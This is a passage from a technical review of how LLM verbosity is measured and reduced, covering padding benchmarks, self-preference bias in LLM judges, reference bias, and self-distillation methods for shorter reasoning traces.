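The main danger in judging padding this way is that the model's shorter version may leave out something the reader needs. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a pair of shoes, and it replies, "Yes, you can return them for a full refund within 30 days, as long as you haven't worn them outside." A good short version is "Yes, for a full refund within 30 days if you haven't worn them outside", which cuts the reply from 20 words to 14, a ratio of 0.7. If the model also drops the condition and writes only "Yes, for a full refund within 30 days", the ratio falls to 0.4 and the original reply looks badly padded.

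A second chatbot might leave out the condition and reply, "Yes, you can return them for a full refund within 30 days." This reply has 12 words and shortens to the same eight-word version, so its ratio is 0.67. The incomplete reply scores higher than the complete one, which got 0.4. If the short version had kept the condition, the complete reply would have scored slightly higher instead. Over many answers, this error would favour models that leave conditions out, and training on the scores would encourage models to omit them.

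ConCISE guards against this with its second prompt, the yes-or-no check on meaning and on names, dates and places. But the formula doesn't use the verdict, and Ghafari and colleagues don't explain what to do with a version that fails. The condition about wearing the shoes contains no name, date or place, so only the general question about meaning could detect its loss.

The verdict is also a model's judgment, and models are poor at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Model judges of eight designs compared the notes with a transcript of the consultation. They gave the faulty note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts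 in the transcript and checking each one worked better than asking whether anything was missing, but even the more sensitive version of this method caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

A short answer is easier to check than a medical consultation, so the verdicts in ConCISE may be more reliable than verdicts on consultations. However, Fox and colleagues cite an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models saw the original and edited texts side by side and were still much worse at finding deletions than insertions. In an example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests models on court cases, a summary correctly reported that a contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions, but it left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's rebuttal. The model Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary, but the legal expert did not.

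A stricter test of equivalence can instead reject good short versions. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, asked models to answer questions in a telegraphic style, without small words such as articles and prepositions. They then used an entailment model to test whether each model's short and full answers to a question followed from each other. Across six models, 52% of the short answers were correct but failed this test. Adeyemi and colleagues describe the difference as one of wording and don't claim that content was lost.

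A test for padding should check whether the short version keeps everything the question calls for. Two-way entailment is probably the wrong standard because it requires everything in the long answer to follow from the short one, so a short answer that sensibly leaves out a worked explanation will fail. The checking prompt in ConCISE doesn't include the question, so the model can't directly judge whether the short version keeps what the question calls for.

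### Starting from a minimal answer

Another approach is to decide in advance how short a good answer can be. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) criticise ConCISE for using the original answer as its reference rather than the shortest adequate answer. Their benchmark, YapBench, contains 304 prompts that need only a short reply. Of these, 126 are factual questions and 118 ask for a single line of code or a command. The other 60 are unclear or empty messages, such as a row of dots, usually best answered with a brief request for clarification.

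The research team prepared a minimal answer to each prompt and trimmed it in internal review to the shortest form that was still correct and clear. They rewrote or removed prompts on which they kept disagreeing. If a model's reply has *L* characters and the minimal answer has *B*, the excess is

YapScore = max(0, *L* − *B*).

For the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", the minimal answer is "Jupiter". Gemini 3 Pro added the planet's mass, its diameter in miles and kilometres, and the number of Earths that would fit inside it. YapBench counts all of this as excess. ConCISE might not, because a model shortening the answer while preserving its meaning could reasonably keep those facts. Similarly, the history of the thermometer in the answer about Mount Everest might be concise but still irrelevant. A shortened copy is most useful for finding wordy phrasing, while a minimal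 answer also helps identify irrelevant facts.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models and averaged each model's median excess across the three categories. The results ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the top-ranked models, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. A model could be brief with one type of prompt and wordy with another. GPT-5 had a median excess of 8.5 characters on factual questions but 272.5 on unclear messages, where models often guessed what the user wanted instead of asking. GPT-4o's median excess was 48.5 characters on factual questions and 395.5 on requests for code. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

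People choose YapBench's minimal answers, so a model can't lower the standard by omitting the same condition from both its answer and its summary. But YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, and it gives a perfect score to any reply shorter than the minimal answer. Borisov and colleagues accept this because the questions are easy enough for nearly every model to answer. They also acknowledge that their choice of minimal answers is partly subjective, even for these questions.

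People would find it much harder to agree on a minimal answer to a legal question or a request for advice. A model's own shortened version has the advantage of being available for any answer. As a practical compromise, a person can list the facts and conditions a good answer must contain, and accept a shortened version only if it keeps them.

### How much a rewrite removes

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied shortening as a way to transmit models' answers in as little data as possible, partly so that a data centre could strictly limit its outgoing data and make its models harder to steal. In one of their methods, a model solves a problem in full and then rewrites its solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough information for a reader to infer the answer.

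The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but they lost less than three quarters of the information. Rinberg and colleagues also compressed the texts with a program that uses a language model's predictions to store predictable words in less space. On competition maths problems, a typical solution by Claude Haiku 4.5 shrank by 72%, from about 2,100 characters to 590, but its compressed size fell by only 40–50%. The rewriting had removed predictable phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which took up little space in the compressed file, so the remaining text held more information per character.

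Length ratios can therefore exaggerate how much a shorter version has lost. Compressed size isn't an exact measure of useful content either, because it also reflects unusual wording. But it does suggest that a ratio of 0.25 doesn't mean 75% of the answer was padding, and that ratios are safer for comparing similar answers than for stating how much of one answer was unnecessary.

Rewriting reduced accuracy little, if at all. On 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, about 70–71% of Claude Opus 4.5's rewrites had the right answer, about the same share as for single full solutions. Choosing the most compressible of several rewrites made almost no difference.

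A correct final answer is a low bar for a maths solution, though, because a student may need the steps. In a harder check, Rinberg and colleagues hid the final answer before the model wrote its short version, then had the model work out the answer from what it had written. They concede that a rewrite could pass by giving away clues without preserving the reasoning. A capable model might also solve the problem again. They didn't ask people to rate the rewrites and didn't measure clarity, completeness or teaching value. They also warn that choosing the most compressible text may work against explanations that are long for good reasons, such as those written for learners.

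### Whether short and long answers agree

To look for padding in a long answer, a developer could ask the model for a short answer in a new session, instead of shortening the long one, and compare the two. This would be reasonable if the model gave the same facts at either length. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested whether models do, using 600 Wikipedia topics and five factual questions about each, written with the help of OpenAI's o3-mini. Sixteen small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered each question separately and also answered one long question that asked for all five facts.

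For almost every model, the two answers to a question were both right or both wrong 73–78% of the time. In every model, both answers were wrong more often than both were right. Two wrong answers counted as aligned even if they differed. For example, when the correct dates were 264 to 241 BCE, the answers "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" counted as aligned.

Someone using one answer to check the other doesn't know which is right and can see only whether the facts match. The following shares are invented but fit the ranges in the study:

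| Short answer | Long answer | Share of questions | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 25% | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 15% | No |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | No |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 20% | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 30% | No |

The short answer is right 40% of the time overall. When it matches the long answer, which happens on 45% of questions, it is right 56% of the time (25 ÷ 45), so a match is some evidence that the fact is correct, but far from proof. When they differ, the short answer is right 27% of the time, the long answer is right 18% of the time, and neither is right 55% of the time. Replacing the long answer's fact with the short answer's would therefore usually still leave an error. Larger models get more facts right, so a match between their short and long answers should be more reliable.

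In all but the two smallest models, the short answers were more accurate than the long ones. Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily, from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Facts were more likely to be correct after a run of correct ones and more likely to be wrong after a run of errors. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to momentum within the answer, but some of it may reflect the topics, half of which were popular and half obscure. The long questions also asked for more information, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of writing more words about a single fact.

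A shortened copy of the long answer is still the better reference for judging padding, because a fresh short answer may give different facts. A developer who wants to check the less reliable later facts in a long answer would do better to ask the model about each one separately and look up any where the two answers differ.

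## Whether models favour their own summaries when they judge

A model that judges summaries will sometimes have to compare its own with another model's. If it favours its own, its verdicts will be unfair even when it can tell good summaries from bad ones. Researchers use the term self-preference for a judge's tendency to choose its own output more often than an equally good one from another model. Ensuring that the outputs in a test are equally good is hard, and some of the best-known evidence for self-preference has weakened as the tests have improved.

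### Early experiments with news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 on 2,000 news articles from two datasets that also included human-written summaries. Each model summarised half the articles in one sentence and the other half in three or four short highlights.

Each model then received an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and had to choose the one it preferred. In a separate test, it had to identify the one it had written. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries. Averaging mattered because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

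GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could do so only when the alternative was human-written. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries more strongly over human ones than over other models'. When two models judged the same pair of summaries, the scores they gave their own added up to more than 1. For example, GPT-4 might give its own summary 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.6. If both had judged accurately by the same standard, the total would have been 1.

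Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Across the trained models, those that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, followed the same trend. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. With the one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs. Swapping the labels had no clear effect with the highlights or on Llama 2.

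They present this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference. A model might also prefer its own summary without recognising it, because it writes and judges by the same standard. The more serious gap is that nobody rated the summaries' quality, so some of the preferences may have been justified. One dataset uses the opening sentences of BBC articles, which Maynez and colleagues found were often unfaithful, and a model that rates its own summary above one of these could well be right.

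### The familiarity explanation

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

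If a model assigns each token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text has a perplexity of 4. A model's own text tends to have a low perplexity because the model wrote it by choosing words to which it assigned a high probability.

One test used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which agreed with people more often when people preferred the other model's reply. But the gap may exaggerate GPT-4's bias, because people preferred its reply in 88% of these cases and the remaining 12% may include many close calls.

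Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for the six open models. Four of them favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, by about the same margin whether or not they had written the reply themselves. If familiarity is the cause, a judge could favour its own summaries without being able to recognise them, and it would favour another model's summary in a similar style just as much.

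The perplexity explanation remains untested for GPT-4, which had the largest gap, because its perplexities weren't available. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was related to self-recognition and output length, but less so to perplexity. The cause of self-preference is therefore still uncertain.

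### Merit, guesswork and bias

A judge can choose its own summary for two reasons that have nothing to do with bias. The summary may be the better one, or the judge may be unable to tell and pick at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that helps to separate these explanations. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own output really is better, according to some independent standard. Let *b* be the rate at which the judge chooses its own output when it is better, and *w* the rate at which it does so when it is worse. The judge then chooses its own output in Acc × *b* + (1 − Acc) × *w* of all comparisons. Subtracting Acc, the share it deserved to win, gives

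bias = (1 − Acc) × *w* − Acc × (1 − *b*).

Suppose Acc is 0.6, *w* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.9. In 100 comparisons, the judge's own summary is better in 60, and the judge chooses it in 54 of them. It is worse in the other 40, and the judge chooses it in 16 of them. The judge therefore chooses its own summary 70 times, although it is better in only 60, so the bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

The 6 wins that the judge failed to award itself partly hide the 16 undeserved wins, so Roytburg and colleagues focus on *w*, the rate of undeserved wins.

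But a high *w* doesn't prove self-preference either. A judge that decides by tossing a coin has *b* = *w* = 0.5, which reduces the formula to

bias = 0.5 − Acc.

A model that judges by coin flip has no preference for its own summaries, but picks them half the time. If its summaries are better in only 20% of comparisons, it will appear to favour itself by 30 percentage points. If they are better in 60%, it will appear to be biased against itself by 10 points. Weak models write worse summaries and struggle to judge them, so they will tend to look the most biased towards themselves.

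This may explain a result in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the study, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compared their own replies to general requests with those of Llama 3.1 70B. The independent standard was the majority verdict of three other models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a bias of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models favour themselves less, but a very small model that guessed would produce much the same figures.

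### Swapping in another model's output

To test for guesswork, Roytburg and colleagues take a comparison that the judge's own output deserved to lose and replace that output with another model's output for the same task, which also deserved to lose to the same opponent. The judge then compares the replacement with the opponent. If the judge gives its own inferior output an average probability of 40% of being better and gives the replacement 35%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

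They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. In 44% of the experiments, none remained or the judge favoured the replacement. The 10.4% averages very different results, so it doesn't mean that every judge kept about a tenth of its apparent bias.

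The Qwen2.5 models show how much the control can change the picture. This table covers the replies that deserved to lose to Llama 3.1 70B's:

| Model size (parameters) | Probability given to own inferior reply | Difference from the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | +3.3 points |
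| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model was almost exactly as likely to accept an inferior reply as to reject it, whether the reply was its own or a replacement, so it was apparently guessing. The larger models were much better at rejecting inferior replies, but they rejected their own less often. Here, a larger judge would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would favour its own replies.

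Larger Qwen models also kept a bias towards their own answers on other tasks. The 72-billion-parameter model favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points in maths, 19 in a multiple-choice exam and 10 in programming, though these figures come from only 20, 50 and 45 examples respectively.

This could happen because a model repeats its own mistakes when it judges, so Roytburg and colleagues also allowed only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model's bias stayed at about 12 points, and the 72-billion-parameter model's fell from about 13 to 8. A model therefore seems to favour something about its own wording or reasoning.

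Panickssery and colleagues' finding that models favour their own news summaries did not hold under the control. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries probabilities of 47–50%, which was 18 to 23 points lower than the 67–70% or so they gave to replacements from other models. Both judges therefore appeared to favour other models' inferior summaries over their own.

These negative figures are uncertain. Each comes from only 59 to 173 comparisons, and GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, using a prompt that the researchers had checked against a small human-labelled set. The replacements may also have been better than the summaries they replaced, since two summaries can lose to the same opponent without being equally bad. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges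 and the models supplying their replacements had similar overall win rates, but this doesn't guarantee that each replacement was similar in quality to the summary it replaced. The result casts serious doubt on the original claim but doesn't establish that models are biased against their own summaries.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced the bias in some experiments, but some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

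### Differences between models

Other studies also find bias in both directions. Min and colleagues had four models score summaries in English and Chinese, then compared each model's scores for its own summaries with the average scores from the other evaluators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. The study tests summaries directly, but its baseline is other models' scores rather than people's. A model that scores every summary generously would also appear to favour its own in this comparison.

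Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid the second problem. They collected answers to 100 general requests from 20 models and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged these equally good pairs in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times.

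To measure a judge's general habits, Yang and colleagues also gave it pairs of equally good answers written by other models, and recorded how often it chose the one they had picked out in advance. The bias is the rate at which the judge chose its own answer minus this baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −22.9 points. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

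Some of the pairs were probably unequal in quality. Human experts who grouped answers of similar quality agreed with the automatic method 79.8% of the time, in a test that concentrated on difficult cases. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate one model's answers, that model will look biased against itself when it correctly prefers the alternatives. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a particular judge favours its own work without testing it.

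Yang and colleagues had judges with a large bias choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Rewriting the texts in a shared style can also reduce the bias. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' replies in the same "attractive" style, the bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 3.3 to 1.4. This fits the idea that judges respond to familiar wording, although rewriting may also have made the replies more equal in quality.

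### Preference for machine-written summaries

A judge that doesn't favour its own summaries may still prefer machine-written ones in general. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) on 562 news and how-to articles. The models compared human summaries with machine-written ones of similar length, about 100 words, and saw each pair in both orders.

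The judges rarely chose the human summary in both orders. All but the smallest judge preferred the machine's summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one. When the two summaries were very similar, the judges mostly chose by position, picking either the first or the second in both orders. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B showed much the same preference for summaries written by a weak model with 1 billion parameters.

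Fang and colleagues interpret this as a bias, possibly towards a style that language models share. But they had no human ratings of the summaries. About half of the human summaries came from one of the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used, and some may have been worse than the machines' versions. The study shows that these judges' choices conflict with the assumption that the human summary is better, but not whether the choices or the assumption is correct.

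Because models may share a style, switching to another model as a neutral judge may remove self-preference but leave a preference for machine-written text.

### Grading against a list of criteria

Much of the evidence so far comes from asking a judge which of two outputs is better. A judge can instead check an output against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "mentions that swimmers must book ahead". Pombal and colleagues tested whether rubrics reduce self-preference, using 12 models as both writers and judges.

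They compared how often each judge wrongly marked a criterion as met in its own outputs and in those of unrelated models:

ratio = false passes for own outputs ÷ false passes for unrelated models' outputs.

Both figures are shares of the criteria that the outputs failed. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of those by unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5. Using a ratio removes the effect of general leniency, since a judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1.

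The first tests used criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether a reply avoided commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming problems, where the criteria were tests that the code had to pass, GPT-5's ratio was 20. A ratio this high can come from few errors, and GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the programming criteria overall. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 on the three harder groups.

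Repeated mistakes may contribute to this result as well, and hiding the author's identity wouldn't remove them.

When judging medical conversations against human-written criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher, while the Llama 4 models showed no strong preference for their own family. Models favoured themselves more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

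In the test with checkable instructions, rubrics produced much less self-preference than direct comparisons, but were no better than asking for one overall score per output. Taking the majority verdict of several models reduced the bias further without eliminating it. For summaries, this suggests asking whether each key fact is present instead of which summary is best. A criterion such as "explains the rules clearly" would leave more room for the judge's preferences.

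### When the bias is in the reference

All these experiments test for bias in the judge. When a model's own summary is the reference, the reference can also introduce bias, because even an unbiased judge that follows its instructions perfectly will favour texts that resemble it. Deutsch and colleagues made a similar argument that automatic graders favour models similar to themselves.

The notice about the town pool makes this easy to see. Suppose two models each write a summary containing five of its ten facts. Model A includes the reopening date, the length and cost of the repairs, the new roof and the adult price. Model B includes the reopening date, the prices for adults and children, and the two conditions, which are booking ahead and bringing an adult with any child under 12. A judge gives one point for every fact that a summary shares with the reference:

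| Who wrote the reference | Facts in the reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, in another session | Date, length of repairs, roof, both prices | 4 | 3 |
| Model B, in another session | Date, opening time, adult price, both conditions | 2 | 4 |
| Model C | Date, length of repairs, both prices, booking | 3 | 4 |
| A person | Date, opening time, both prices, booking | 2 | 4 |

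The judge counts correctly every time, and a simple program could do the counting. Yet model A wins only when the judge uses A's own reference. Hiding the authors' names from the judge or rewriting everything in a neutral style wouldn't change the result, because the advantage comes from which facts the reference contains.

A language-model judge may give summaries worded like the reference a second advantage. Having the reference in its prompt makes similar text more predictable to the judge. If judges do favour predictable text, these summaries could score higher even when they contain no more of the right facts.

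The size of these effects for real summaries is uncertain. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* suggests that models from different families agree about what to keep as often as models from the same family do. If so, a model's own reference may give it only a small advantage in the choice of facts, but different models' references may also leave out the same facts.

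### Replacing the reference

A developer can test for this bias by changing only who wrote the reference summaries. The developer scores the same set of outputs three times, using summaries by the model itself, by another model and by humans, and checks whether the ranking changes. Krumdick and colleagues made similar substitutions with answers to questions.

The size of the effect can be calculated as well. Let *D*(*r*) be model A's average score minus model B's when the judge uses references from author *r*. The advantage that model A gets from its own references, compared with those of author *r*, is

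*D*(A) − *D*(*r*).

In the pool example, *D*(A) is 4 − 3 = 1, while *D*(C) is 3 − 4 = −1. Model A therefore gains two points out of five when the reference is its own instead of model C's, and three points when it is its own instead of the person's. A single document is weak evidence, so a real test would average over many.

The ranking can change even if the original references weren't biased, because two sets of references from the same model also differ. The developer should therefore also replace the model's summaries with a second set from the same model. If that changes the ranking about as much as using another model's summaries does, the references are too noisy. The new references also need to be about as long, faithful and complete as the old ones. Otherwise the ranking may change because the references got better or worse, a problem that also affects Roytburg and colleagues' replacements.

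Human references need checking too, as the BBC summaries show. If both models' references produce one ranking and the human references produce another, the models may overlook the same things, or the human summaries may be poor. Reading the source texts for the outputs whose scores changed most would help to decide which.

The judge should stay the same while the references change, and ideally it should be a model that wrote neither the outputs nor the references. If that isn't possible, the developer can try every judge with every set of references. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a fully crossed design of this kind to study whether judges favour models from their own family. If model A does well only when it is the judge, the judge is probably the problem. The references are probably the problem if A does well with every judge but only when it wrote the references.

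A dataset of code summaries has most of what such a test would need. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, collected summaries of 198 Java and Python functions from five models and from the code's developers. Three people scored each of the 1,163 summaries for content, conciseness and clarity, and agreed fairly well about content. A researcher could use each model's summaries, and then the developers', as the references, score the rest against them, and see which references give a ranking closest to the human scores. The human scores would also show whether the developers' summaries were good enough to be the standard.

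When the task is to judge padding, the test should use a different model to shorten the answers. Suppose model A cuts its own 100-word answers to 80 words, while model B cuts the same answers to 50 without losing anything the reader needs. Model A has then missed much of its own padding, and its ConCISE score would be too high. If model B just cuts more than model A from everyone's answers, every model's score will fall by a similar proportion and the ranking will stay the same. If model A drops in the ranking when model B shortens the answers, model A's own shortened versions had left in some of its padding.

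## Training a model on its own shortened outputs

A flawed reference can do more lasting harm in training than in judging, because training changes the model. Training can use a model's shortened output as text for the model to imitate or as part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

Most of the evidence on imitation concerns reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers want shorter traces because every token takes time and money to generate. Traces for maths problems are also convenient to study because researchers can detect harm from shortening by checking the final answer, which they can't do with ordinary prose.

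### Imitating a shorter version

Self-distillation trains a model to reproduce what the same model does under a better prompt. To teach brevity, a developer gives one copy of the model, the student, only the question. Another copy, the teacher, gets the question along with an instruction to be brief or a shorter version of the answer. At each point in a text, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If *x* is the question, *b* is the teacher's extra input and *y* is a text of *T* tokens, the quantity to minimise is

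*L*(θ) = Σₜ *D*[π_θ(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π₀(· | *x*, *b*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)], summed over *t* = 1 to *T*,

where π_θ is the student, π₀ is the teacher and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before token *t*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the model has just reached the right answer. The student has a 60% chance of starting another check and a 40% chance of stopping, while the teacher's chances are 20% and 80%. The divergence at this point is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. Training reduces this divergence by making the student stop more often, until it is brief even without the instruction.

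A developer can also train on finished short texts instead of the teacher's probabilities, by raising the probability of each token given only the question. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) have the model write several reasoning traces for each question and keep the shortest one that reaches the correct answer. They select traces separately for each question because hard questions need longer traces and would rarely appear among the shortest traces overall. They also argue that a model is more likely to keep its abilities when it trains on text it could have written anyway.

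A trace chosen this way isn't a summary, because the model wrote it without seeing the longer ones. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also have the model shorten the chosen trace. They had used reinforcement learning to train a trillion-parameter model to solve maths problems. Its traces had become long and repetitive, and they kept growing even on easy questions that it already answered correctly. The researchers therefore sampled several traces per question, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model remove any parts it considered redundant. They then trained the original model, from before the reinforcement learning, on the shortened traces.

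Accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points on all seven maths tests, for example from 84.2% to 88.1% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The gain can't be attributed to shortening alone, because the new training data also excluded every trace with a wrong answer. The trained model averaged 6,368 tokens on AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, less than half as many as the others, but other stages of training also affected that figure.

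This procedure checks the answer before shortening the trace. Checking again afterwards would catch a changed answer but not a missing step, because a shortened trace can omit an essential part of the argument and still end with the right number.

### Learning brevity without writing a summary

Ruan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation*, get a training signal for brevity without producing any shortened text. The model answers a question normally. A frozen copy of the model, with the weights it had before training, then reads the answer twice, once with a prompt that calls for little reasoning and once with a prompt that calls for a lot. Each token gets the score

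*A*ₜ = log π₀(*y*ₜ | *x*, brief, *y*₍<ₜ₎) − log π₀(*y*ₜ | *x*, thorough, *y*₍<ₜ₎).

If "Therefore" has a probability of 0.4 under the brief prompt and 0.1 under the thorough one, its score is ln 4, or about 1.39, and training makes it more likely. If the probabilities for "Wait" are reversed, its score is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. The calculation does not include length or whether the answer is right.

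They tested this on nine sets of questions about images, with these average results:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 52.9% | 56.7% | 2,120 | 760 |
| 4 billion | 65.8% | 65.9% | 1,260 | 580 |
| 8 billion | 67.3% | 67.3% | 1,140 | 520 |
| 122 billion | 79.2% | 80.7% | 3,420 | 2,810 |

Three of the models wrote less than half as much as before, with no loss of average accuracy. Part of the smallest model's gain may come from a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, since shorter answers are less likely to be cut off.

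Averages can also hide losses on individual tests. When Ruan and colleagues trained the smallest model with an 8-billion-parameter teacher instead of its own frozen copy, accuracy rose on seven of the nine tests but fell by 1.8 and 0.5 points on the other two. The model's answers on those two were already short, so they had less text that could be cut without harming accuracy, and training shortened them by a further 71% and 82%.

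Comparing the two prompts was essential. With the larger teacher, rewarding tokens only for being likely under the brief prompt made answers slightly longer, at 2,250 tokens, while comparing their probabilities under the two prompts cut answers to 910. A wordy sentence can be quite probable under either prompt, so its probability under one prompt is a poor indicator of whether it is padding.

### Who should do the shortening

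A larger model may be better at deciding what to cut. Yang and colleagues' method has a small student write a reasoning trace and a larger teacher summarise it, with instructions to keep everything useful for answering the question and add nothing. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, compared this with letting the student summarise its own traces. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher Qwen3-8B. In both versions the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities, so the comparison isolates who wrote the summary:

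| Training | Questions solved within four attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 8,200 |
| On the student's own summaries | 70.5% | 7,900 |
| On the teacher's summaries | 71.3% | 6,100 |

The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of summary is small, but the teacher's summaries made the student much more concise.

One AIME problem shows how a model can fail after training on its own summaries. The task is to find a lower limit on the square of one diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a curve. The student trained on its own summaries found that the square equals 80 plus a multiple of another quantity, assumed that this quantity could be zero, and answered 80. The shape of the rhombus rules out zero, and the correct answer is 480. The student trained on the teacher's summaries kept that constraint and answered correctly in fewer tokens. A single problem can't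 establish that the summaries caused the mistake, but it is the kind of mistake one would expect if a model had learned from summaries that leave out conditions.

A larger teacher isn't always better. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% accuracy with 760 tokens when a frozen copy of itself did the scoring, and 57.0% with 910 tokens when the 8-billion-parameter model did. The larger model only scored tokens in these experiments, whereas in the other study it had to decide what to leave out of a text. Ability may matter more for writing a good summary than for telling brief wording from thorough wording.

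### Filtering the outputs

The methods of Munkhbat and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues require knowing which final answers are correct. Yang and colleagues do not check answers, and acknowledge that their student model may learn from incorrect traces. Ruan and colleagues also train without checking answers, but they needed an answer key to select questions that another model had answered correctly on only some attempts.

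Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether a model can do the filtering itself. They didn't shorten anything, so their experiment is evidence about filters rather than brevity. A model wrote up to eight solutions to each question and then put every solution through three checks:

1. It guessed the question from the solution alone, and compared its guess with the real question.
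2. It looked for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judged whether the solution was correct.

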